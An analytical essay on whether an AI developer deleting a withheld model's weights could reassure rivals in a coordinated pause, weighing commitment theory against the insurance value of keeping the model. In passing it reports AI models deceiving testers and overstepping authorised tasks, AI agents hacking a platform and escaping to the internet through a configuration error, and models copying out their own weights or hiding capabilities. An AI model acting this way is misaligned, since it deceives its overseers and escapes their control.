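# Deleting a Withheld AI Model as a Credible Commitment in a Coordinated Pause

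## What deleting a withheld model means, and why the question arises

An AI developer might delete a withheld model to convince its rivals and governments that it will keep its promise in a *coordinated pause*, an agreement among developers or states to stop building or using models beyond a set limit. A developer that joins may already have a *withheld model*, one beyond the limit that it has trained but keeps from release. Its rivals, who know about the model or suspect it exists, have to decide how far to trust a company that could break its promise very quickly. The question is whether deleting the model would give them good reason to trust the company more.

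### What a pausing developer still holds

Current AI models consist mainly of *weights*, the trained numbers that turn an input into an output. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the core of the work as training a predictor on a very large corpus. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this across the whole corpus takes large clusters of specialised chips a long time. This first stage, *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model works by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests.

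All of the training expense goes into finding the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Once the developer has them, they are a set of files that cost about as much to copy as any other very large files. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without the engineers who built it or the data it was trained on.

A developer that stops all training on the day a pause begins still has its best model. It can use the model inside the company, where no customer sees it, release it at short notice, train it further, or have it write code and training data for a successor. Developers already use unreleased models internally. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and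 an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems.

A developer *holds* when it keeps the pause, and *breaks* when it uses the withheld model or resumes forbidden work. If it has stored the weights, it can break by loading them onto chips. If it has deleted them, it must first train an equivalent model, and the time this takes is the *rebuild time*. For example, with invented numbers, if loading takes one day and rebuilding takes 150, deletion gives rivals 149 more days to notice a forbidden training run and react to it, which helps only if they are watching for one.

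### Deletion and the measures that resemble it

*Deletion* means destroying every copy of the weights, so that the developer can recover the model only by retraining it. This has to include checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved partway through training. A company that destroyed the final version but kept a late checkpoint, or the base model, could redo the last stages of training for a fraction of the original cost. Its claim to have deleted the model would be true in a sense, but it would have given up little.

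Even after full deletion, the developer still has the data, code, chips and staff, and knows that this particular training recipe works. It gives up a head start, which probably shrinks as chips and training methods improve.

Non-release is much weaker because it changes only who may use the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also doesn't reassure a rival worried about what a lab does in private, since the rival learns nothing about that from the absence of a product. Some versions of a slowdown would consist mostly of non-release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research itself is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. An industry that paused in that way would accumulate withheld models.

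Switching a model off goes further, because it stops internal use too. OpenAI has built a system for this called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research task gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model has to request permission before it produces an answer. When someone stops a task, the system refuses the request, and output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests to the models it covers fail until the service returns. This looks useful as a safety measure, but it is a weak promise to outsiders because the company keeps the weights and can switch the model back on. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored access (Fortune, 2026).

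*Custody* is a middle option between switching a model off and deleting it. The weights are kept, but behind locks or with keepers that the developer cannot override alone. For example, a developer might encrypt the files and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could open them without the other. Custody can be reversed by agreement, while reversing deletion requires retraining the model. Several disputes in later sections are mainly about whether that reversibility is an advantage or a loophole.

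### Two ways deletion could persuade

A *commitment device* is an act that removes or penalises a person's or company's own later options so that others can rely on its conduct. Deleting a withheld model can serve this purpose whatever the developer privately intends, because a company that secretly hopes to break the pause cannot do so quickly with a model it no longer has. This requires that the weights are really gone and that rebuilding the model would take a long time.

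A *costly signal* is an act that reveals intentions because someone with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. The following rough application to model weights is reconstructed from general theory. Suppose one developer intends to keep to the pause, another intends to break it, and both want others to believe they will keep to it. The honest developer cannot use the model during the pause anyway, so by deleting it, it loses only what the model would be worth afterwards, while the dishonest one loses the model at exactly the time it planned to use it. Deletion distinguishes the two if being believed is worth more than the honest developer's loss and less than the dishonest one's. That condition fails if the model would be so valuable after the pause that honest developers refuse to delete it, or if being believed is so valuable that a dishonest developer deletes its model, benefits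 from the trust and starts rebuilding.

Both mechanisms concern credibility, which is separate from safety. A developer might have good reason to destroy a model that it cannot control, or that thieves might steal, even if no rival believed the announcement. A well-behaved model could still frighten competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

The question matters in practice because in 2026 leading developers began to talk openly about slowing down while they held models well ahead of the ones they sold. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and by September more than 1,300 had. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated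 research*), but they said that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (letter reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem in terms of game theory. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by breaking the pause, whatever the other does. If the labs are literally in that situation, reassurance is almost useless, because a rival that fully believed in your restraint would still break the pause. Reassurance matters in an *assurance game*, where each side prefers to keep the pause if it expects the other to. The letter is compatible with either game. The people asking for tools to slow down together may well be people who would keep a pause if they could trust the rest, but their employers may not share that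 preference.

OpenAI stopped some of its own work after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios described the decision more narrowly, as a pause on "some model work" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*), and reported that OpenAI still meant to release Astra, the delayed model, eventually (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Anthropic, by contrast, held that month that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

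The training freeze lasted two weeks. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes the offline imitation of the web that replaced it, which has its own search index, copies of pages and a message board.

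These were real interruptions but not coordinated pauses, because OpenAI began and ended them on its own judgement and no other developer had agreed to stop in return. OpenAI therefore had no counterpart to reassure with a commitment device. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, made a related objection. He told Axios that if people want to stay in charge, it will take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

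Proposals for something joint came in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models' capabilities. His plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
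2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said pacing does not mean halting training. He hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and said his company would also adopt the evaluators. The plan matters for deletion mainly because its audiences differ in whom they trust. An evaluator with employee-like access might persuade a rival company in the same country but might do very little to persuade a foreign government that distrusts the evaluator as well as the company.

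### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The clearest example of a withheld model in 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it did so because, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users.

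Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called the decision a cancellation, and Rai called it a shelving. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI itself said in a document of 18 November that it was postponing the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria. All three terms concern the model's release. A company that wants more time to bring a model up to standard presumably still has the weights, and may well be working on them. The decision did not slow the product line for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out for professional use on 17 November.

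GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of non-release. OpenAI cited its own safety standard as the reason and mentioned no bargain. Someone who read only that OpenAI had scrapped the launch could easily mistake this for a much more final measure than the one the company described.

### Where things stood in late November

On 22 November Pachocki came closer than anyone above to proposing a coordinated pause. He suggested "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that perplexity per token is not directly comparable between developers. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many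 more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which by itself lowers their perplexity per token. A naive comparison would therefore place Anthropic's models much nearer to any fixed limit. The proposal allows for other measurements, so the objection is not fatal. But any limit determines which existing models are forbidden, and a developer that might have to delete any model beyond it would fight hard over the unit of measurement.

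Two days later Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Because these accounts are anonymous, it is hard to judge how much support each side had. An Anthropic spokesperson said on the record that pretraining for a recent model had been delayed to allow for more security. Exame noted that neither company had announced a general suspension and that Pachocki's proposal was not a commitment to stop.

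### Four positions

Little has been published on deleting a withheld model as a pledge. Work on pauses themselves is easier to find. For example, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities and focuses on what developers do when a model fails them. Most of the case for and against deletion has to come from commitment theory, so the positions below are reconstructions.

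- **Delete.** A developer that destroys the weights gives up its quickest means of breaking the pause, and others can rely on it for that reason.
- **Keep.** The withheld model is insurance against a rival who cheats, and a developer that throws it away may leave itself, and perhaps the pause, worse off.
- **Deletion proves nothing.** Weights are so easy to copy that outsiders cannot tell a developer that deleted its model from one that hid a copy.
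- **Delete only in exchange.** A developer should destroy its model when it gets something verified in return, such as a rival's matching deletion or access for inspectors, and not before.

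## The case for deletion: giving up the means to break the pause

The case for deletion builds on the idea that people can gain by giving up options. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

### Burning bridges and burning weapons

Schelling's essay is about tactics that rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One of his examples is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Insisting on $16,000 achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

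An army that burns the bridge behind it does something similar. It can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. A developer that deletes its model would be giving up the means to break the pause, so that its rival can expect restraint. The house buyer wants a bigger share at the seller's expense, whereas the developer mainly wants its rival to stop being afraid. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short retrospective from 1993, Schelling mentions older examples of this friendlier use. Ancient enemies drank wine from the same glass and exchanged hostages. Having a son in the enemy's palace gave a king a good reason not to attack it.

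Schelling also saw a weakness in commitments by contract. The seller can find the person who took the bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it, which he will probably accept because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The harder the third party is to reach, the firmer the commitment. A developer's promise to pay a fine for breaking the pause, or its decision to put its weights in custody, would have the same weakness, whereas nobody can release a developer from a deletion.

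The other side must also be able to see and understand a commitment, or else it is, as Schelling writes, a "needless surrender of flexibility". Similarly, he argues that staking one's reputation on a promise works only if others can observe whether it was kept. Outsiders can't see what a company runs internally, so a company that merely promises not to use a withheld model risks little by lying. If it deletes the model instead, outsiders need to verify only the deletion, rather than watch the company for as long as the pause lasts. Verifying the deletion is still difficult because the company could have kept a hidden copy.

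### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their claims believable. A leader *ties his hands* by arranging to be worse off later if he doesn't follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters will be angry to see broken. He *sinks costs* by giving up something now that he can't recover whatever he does next. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) treats this as the distinction between commitment and signalling. Tying hands changes what the leader will want to do later. Sinking costs doesn't, so it can persuade others only as evidence of what he already wanted.

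Real actions often do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state which mobilises its army spends money it won't get back, but also improves its chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Deletion is probably a mixed case as well. The developer sinks a cost because it loses whatever the model would have been worth after the pause, even if it keeps every promise. It also ties its hands, because breaking the pause now requires a long retraining. (The original training bill belongs in neither category, since the developer had already paid it.)

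It matters which of these is persuasive, because there is a strong argument that the sunk cost persuades very little. The argument comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which applies Schelling's and Fearon's ideas to the question of how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't. The leading state can accept a visible loss to signal restraint. The rival then decides whether to attack before the lead becomes overwhelming. If it doesn't, the leading state gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

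Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state would lose 3 in a war, and that dominating its rival would be worth 5 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state will give up as much as 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will give up as much as 8, because avoiding the war also lets it dominate the rival later. An aggressive state will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it made. Patell and Guest prove that this holds in general for their model.

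So a developer that destroys something valuable merely to show that it can bear the loss hasn't shown much. Deletion can show more only because a dishonest developer loses more by it than an honest one does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model would be worth 2 to either developer after the pause, and that the dishonest one expects to gain another 4 by using it secretly during the pause. Deleting the model then means a loss of 2 for the honest developer and 6 for the dishonest one. If being trusted is worth 3 to the honest developer and 5 to the dishonest one, only the honest one deletes.

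Now suppose that rebuilding is quick, so the dishonest developer loses only 1 from the disruption to its plans. Its total loss from deletion falls to 3, which is less than the 5 it gains by being trusted, so it deletes too. In this example, deletion is informative only when rebuilding is slow enough, regardless of how much the developer spent on the model.

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for the stronger kind of act, in which a state makes it difficult or impossible for itself to take the harmful action later. A rival that was confident of such a guarantee would need no further reassurance. Patell and Guest have in mind AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or refuse certain requests even from their owners, and they do not propose deleting weights. For a model that already exists, deletion looks like a simpler version of their idea because it doesn't depend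 on refusals, which nobody knows how to make reliable and which anyone with the weights can cheaply train away.

Two of their worries do apply to deletion, though. AI systems help to build their successors, and they may contribute to inventions that remain useful without them. If a withheld model has spent six months writing code and training data for the next model, the developer still has that work after deleting the model. The developer therefore gives up the most by deleting the model soon after training, or by deleting what it produced as well as the weights.

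### What a fearful rival has to believe

A small game shows when giving up an option changes what a rival does. Two developers have agreed to a pause, and one of them, the leader, has a withheld model. Each can hold to the pause or break it. The payoffs below are invented, and the leader's comes first in each pair.

| | Rival holds | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
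| **Leader breaks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. Each developer does best if both hold, which gets it 4 rather than the 3 it could get by breaking alone. But holding while the other breaks is the worst outcome, and breaking guarantees at least 2.

Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's view, that the leader will hold. If the rival holds, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it expects 4*p*. If it breaks, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise:

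3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, so the rival holds only if it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to hold.

Suppose the rival initially sees a 1/2 chance that the leader will hold. It expects a payoff of 2 from holding and 2.5 from breaking, so it breaks. A leader with the same doubts breaks too, and they end up with 2 each, even though both would have preferred a pause that both sides kept.

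If the leader deletes its model in full view of the rival, the rival's estimate might rise from 1/2 to nearly 1, at least during the rebuild time. Holding is then worth about 4 to the rival and breaking about 3, so it holds. The leader can work this out too and no longer has to worry that the rival will break the pause out of fear, so one deletion can settle the doubts on both sides. Each developer gains 2 more than if both broke the pause, and the leader comes out ahead as long as the deleted model would have been worth less than 2 to it later.

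The rival's confidence that the other side will hold only has to rise from 1/2 to 2/3, well short of certainty. But that threshold depends on how bad it would be to be cheated. If holding alone left the rival with −4 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A government that thinks a rival's secret AI could threaten its survival would presumably have an even higher threshold.

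### A rival who would rather win

Now change one number. Suppose that breaking alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the developer that breaks gets a lead that its competitor can never close. The rival still expects 4*p* from holding, but it now expects this from breaking:

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*

The rival's expected payoff from breaking is larger than its expected payoff from holding, 4*p*, for every possible *p*. When *p* is 1/2, breaking yields 3.5 and holding yields 2. Even when the rival is certain that the leader will hold, breaking yields 5 and holding yields 4. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival breaks whatever it believes the leader will do.

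Deletion then only weakens the leader, which ends up with 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by keeping the model and breaking the pause itself. Deletion may even have made cheating more tempting for a rival, which would no longer have to compete with the leader's model. Schelling makes a related point about nuclear missiles in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he observes that concern about surprise attack can completely reverse the usual disarmament answer on limiting their number.

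Deletion can therefore work on a rival that acts out of fear, but not on one that acts for gain. Much of the disagreement about voluntary pauses is about which kind of rival to expect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that voluntary moratoria on AI will fail for both reasons: militaries want exactly the dangerous capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and each side would carry on because it feared the other's secret work. Deleting a model might reduce that fear, but it wouldn't make militaries want those capabilities any less.

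A leader usually won't know which sort of rival it has. If it expects both sides to break when it keeps its model, keeping is worth 2. If it deletes and holds, it gets 4 from a fearful rival and 0 from a greedy one, so it should delete only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be fearful. If the model would also have been worth 1 after the pause, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and if the model would have been worth 2, no degree of confidence is enough. This assumes that a leader which has deleted its model can't do anything about a rival that breaks. If it could retaliate in some other way, deleting would be a better gamble.

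### Signals between developers who don't trust each other

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled players who don't know whether they can trust each other. He found that costly signals can reassure when trustworthy players will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. He returned to the model in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes explain how it works in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

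Each state in the model is either benign or hostile. A benign state has assurance-game preferences, so it likes mutual cooperation best. A hostile state has prisoner's dilemma preferences, so it would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. *Trust* is the probability that the other state is benign. The two states play two rounds, usually with smaller stakes in the first, and each sees the other's first move before the second round.

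Hostile and benign states lose the same amount if they cooperate and their partner exploits them. But a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit its partner, which a benign state never wanted. A benign state is therefore always somewhat more willing to cooperate, and there is always some range of first-round stakes at which benign states will take the risk and hostile ones won't. Kydd concluded that states that want only security can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start, though with less trust they need to begin with smaller stakes.

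Deletion could be the first-round move in Kydd's account. Deleting an obsolete model gives up so little that a hostile developer would do it too. But an honest developer might refuse to delete a model that its whole future depends on, and its rivals could easily mistake the refusal for bad faith. On Kydd's account, the useful deletions are of models valuable enough that a hostile developer would want to keep them, but not so valuable that an honest one would refuse to delete them.

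Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired participants at random and gave each one either benign or hostile cash payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs and the chance that their partner's were benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

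The results mostly went in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made up less than 60 per cent of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less than the model predicts, especially when trust was low. When players had only a one-third chance of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

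The behavior of students playing for about a dollar is weak evidence of what a government or an AI company would do. But the experiment was meant to be an easy test for the theory, with clear rules and known probabilities, so the shortfall counts against deletion between parties that start out deeply suspicious. An American and a Chinese developer would probably need more than one honest gesture.

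Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's list. *Instalment costs* are those the sender will incur in future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. *Reducible costs* are those the sender incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. This supports the view that token deletions achieve little. It also slightly weakens the case for deletion, because a developer that deletes its model never gets it back, however well it behaves. A developer that puts its weights in custody and recovers them after keeping to the pause incurs something much more like a reducible cost.

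### Theft and escape

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, makes the most direct argument for deleting models on the grounds that nobody can steal a deleted model. He was responding to Anthropic's promise in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models and those it used heavily inside the company.

Häggström accepts that there are decent reasons to keep old models. Customers become attached to them, and researchers want to compare them with newer ones. He also thinks AI welfare calls for some caution, since deleting a model might wrong the model itself. But he firmly rejects the argument that companies should preserve models because a model that expects to be shut down may behave dangerously. He replies that a company should not have built an AI if it has to choose its policies to avoid provoking it.

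Häggström's main objection concerns a company that releases a model and later discovers that it has extremely dangerous abilities, for example in designing biological weapons or in improving itself. This could happen because safety tests are unreliable and a capable model might hide what it can do. The company would have to shut the model down quickly. If the danger is severe enough, Häggström thinks that keeping the weights after the shutdown may be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model or another AI system could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have made its promise.

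He advocates deletion for safety and does not discuss it as a signal to reassure rivals. His argument seems to apply at least as well to a withheld model, which earns nothing from customers. It depends a good deal on how severe the danger is and how secure the storage is. A reader suggested in reply that the company could keep such a model offline in a maximum-security facility, let researchers study it for a while, and delete it on a fixed date. That would preserve most of the scientific value, and it would remove much of the risk if the facility is as secure as its designers believe.

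The pause can also fail through theft, even if the developer keeps every promise, because someone could steal the withheld model and run it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that, at most AI companies, a spy would need only a previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch a project, and they list stealing weights among the things states may do to each other. A rival deciding whether to keep pausing therefore has to trust the developer's security as well as its intentions, and deletion helps with both. But if a thief already has a copy, deletion comes too late and leaves the thief with the only one.

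### Later leaders and preventive attacks

The people who promise to keep a pause may no longer run the company when the pause becomes inconvenient. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. In standard signalling models, a state's aims stay fixed, but real governments change hands and their members change their minds, perhaps especially when great power comes within reach. So even if a signal is honest today, it may not predict what happens in three years.

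Deletion holds up better than a promise when leadership changes. A new chief executive can repudiate a predecessor's promise in an afternoon, but would need the full rebuild time to recover a deleted model. Deletion also protects today's leaders from their own later temptation to break the pause, and leaves the developer's government less to demand if it wants the model for military use. The protection is only partial, because new leaders could still start retraining.

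Finally, deletion gives rivals less reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will try to stop a competitor from getting AI that could dominate them. They expect states to sabotage threatening projects, beginning with spying and with insiders who tamper with weights or training data, then moving to open cyberattacks and possibly strikes on data centres. They regard this threat as a useful deterrent. It also gives a developer that has honestly joined a pause a reason to show rivals that it is harmless.

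A foreign government may not care that the model belongs to a private company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The Chinese government could see an unused model on a company's servers in California much as it would see an undeployed weapon.

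Patell and Guest's model gives a rough idea of how much reassurance is enough. Suppose the rival would lose 3 by launching a preventive attack and 10 by being dominated (these numbers are invented too). It attacks only if it puts the probability of being dominated above 30 per cent. A deletion that lowered its estimate from 40 to 20 per cent would prevent the attack, even though the rival would still be far from trusting. Patell and Guest think real adversaries are uncertain about whether decisive AI superiority is possible and who would get it, so modest reassurance might keep them from attacking.

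How much deletion would lower the estimate depends on what the rival feared. If it feared the stored model in particular, because the developer could put it to use within days, deletion removes most of the danger. Deletion helps less if the rival feared the company's ability to train another such model, since the company would keep its knowledge and its enormous data centres, which were always easier to bomb than the stored model.

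## The case for keeping the model: insurance against a rival who cheats

When a pause begins, the leader doesn't know whether its rival will keep the agreement, whether inspectors will catch cheating, or how dangerous its own withheld model is. In a year it will probably know more about all three. If it has deleted the model by then and discovers that the rival has been cheating, it will have to start a long training run when it is already falling behind. The theory behind this argument for keeping the model comes from environmental economics and nuclear strategy, and its application to model weights is a reconstruction.

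### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs is, in some important cases, itself a reason to restrict the activity. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

The usual example is a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The owner can leave the forest standing this year and still clear it next year, but can't get it back once it is cleared. Suppose nobody knows whether the forest contains anything precious, and a survey will settle the question within a year. An owner who waits can keep the forest if the survey finds something and clear it if not. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that conventional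 analysis misses this value because it compares the average benefits of clearing and preserving as if the owner had to decide today.

Here is the same reasoning for a withheld model, with invented numbers. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 a year to the leader for two years, so deleting the model now is worth 20. If the leader keeps the model, it gets nothing from it in the first year. In the second year the model is worth 50 if the rival turns out to have cheated, which has a probability of 0.3, and nothing otherwise. Keeping the model for good is therefore worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, and deletion looks better. But the leader could also wait a year, keep the model if the rival has cheated, and otherwise delete it and collect 10 for the second year:

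0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22

Waiting is worth 22, which is better than deleting at once.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 result as a difference between two averages. Applied to the leader's choice in the second year, with E for the average over everything that might happen, it becomes:

option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

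The first term is the leader's average payoff if it learns the facts before choosing. The second is its average payoff if it has to choose without knowing them and picks the action that is better on average. In the example these are 22 and 15, so the option value is 7. It can't be negative, because the leader could always ignore what it learned, and it doesn't depend on the leader disliking risk.

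Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. During a pause, a leader that can't see what its rival does in private may learn nothing until the rival has already won. Learning of a breach late may also be of little use, because a stored model doesn't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses while computing power keeps growing, a rival that starts six months behind takes about 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone. If the leader needs a year to notice a breach, its stored model may no longer put it ahead.

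In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction that someone who expects to learn more before later choices will take a more reversible position today, and their data strongly supported it. An honest developer could therefore be reluctant to delete its model simply because it expects to know more soon, and a rival that took this reluctance for bad faith would be mistaken.

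How much option value matters in practice is less clear. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less to the decision than ordinary questions of valuation. The same is probably true of withheld models. The option value of 7 in the example came entirely from the 50 and the 0.3, and no developer has good estimates of either.

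The chance that a rival cheats may depend on whether the leader deletes its model, whereas the chance that a forest contains a rare plant doesn't depend on whether its owner promises to leave it alone. Advocates of deletion expect it to make cheating less likely. The leader can't treat 0.3 as a fixed probability, because its own choice may change it.

### What the leader could do with a stored model

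If the rival breaks the pause, a leader that still has its weights can run the model again within a day or so, and might restore the balance before the rival has gained much. This use of the model also discourages cheating the most, since a rival that expects a quick response has less to gain.

The model could also help defend against the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rival states. If it is good at finding software flaws, its owner's engineers can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker exploits them. If the rival attacks with a forbidden model, the older models that the pause allows may miss flaws that the rival's model finds.

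The leader could also use the withheld model to build a better one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the AI race, assumes that more capable models make research faster. In its calibration, research at the level of "TED-AI", roughly a system that outperforms top human experts, runs ten times as fast as research with an "Automated Coder" on the same computing power. As a result, the first half of the paper's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a leader that has to restart from an older model is much further behind than the difference in test scores suggests.

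Safety research is the one use that doesn't depend on the rival cheating. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, and researchers who want to know why would presumably like to examine the model itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another economic model, offers some theoretical support for giving this use weight. It finds that if computing power isn't growing, a pause in which developers learn nothing only adds exposure to risk, in proportion to its length. The pause would then be worth having only if the developers learned something during it, and their most advanced models may be what they most need to study.

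It would be awkward to write this into an agreement, however. Researchers can't learn much about a model's behaviour without running it, so the pause would need an exception for safety work. Outsiders would then have to distinguish a team studying how the model deceives people from a team using it to write training code. Even if the leader were sincere, insisting on this exception would give its rival a new reason for suspicion.

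### How deletion can tempt a rival

Defenders of keeping the model care most about the leader's ability to respond quickly, because giving it up may change what the rival wants to do. In the assurance game from the case for deletion, each side gets 4 if both hold and 2 if both break. If only one side breaks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The payoff of 3 for breaking alone depends partly on how the leader would respond. The rival's advantage is brief if the leader can load its own model the next day, but the rival may go unmatched for months if the leader first has to retrain.

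Suppose that deletion raises the rival's payoff for breaking alone from 3 to 3 + *d*. Let *q* be the rival's confidence that the leader will hold. The rival expects 4*q* from holding and (3 + *d*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from breaking, so it holds when

*q* ≥ 2 / (3 − *d*)

With *d* = 0 this is the two-thirds threshold of the original game. With *d* = 0.5 the rival has to be 80 per cent confident that the leader will hold, and with *d* = 0.9 about 95 per cent. Deletion raises the rival's confidence, but it may also raise the threshold. If confidence rises from 50 to 90 per cent, deletion works when the threshold rises to 80 per cent, but when it rises to 95 the rival still breaks and the leader no longer has its model.

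Once *d* exceeds 1, breaking alone pays more than mutual restraint, and no amount of confidence is enough. Deletion has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma from the rival's side. A rival that started out merely nervous now has a reason to cheat, even if it fully trusts the leader. (North Korea's government drew a similar lesson from Libya's disarmament.)

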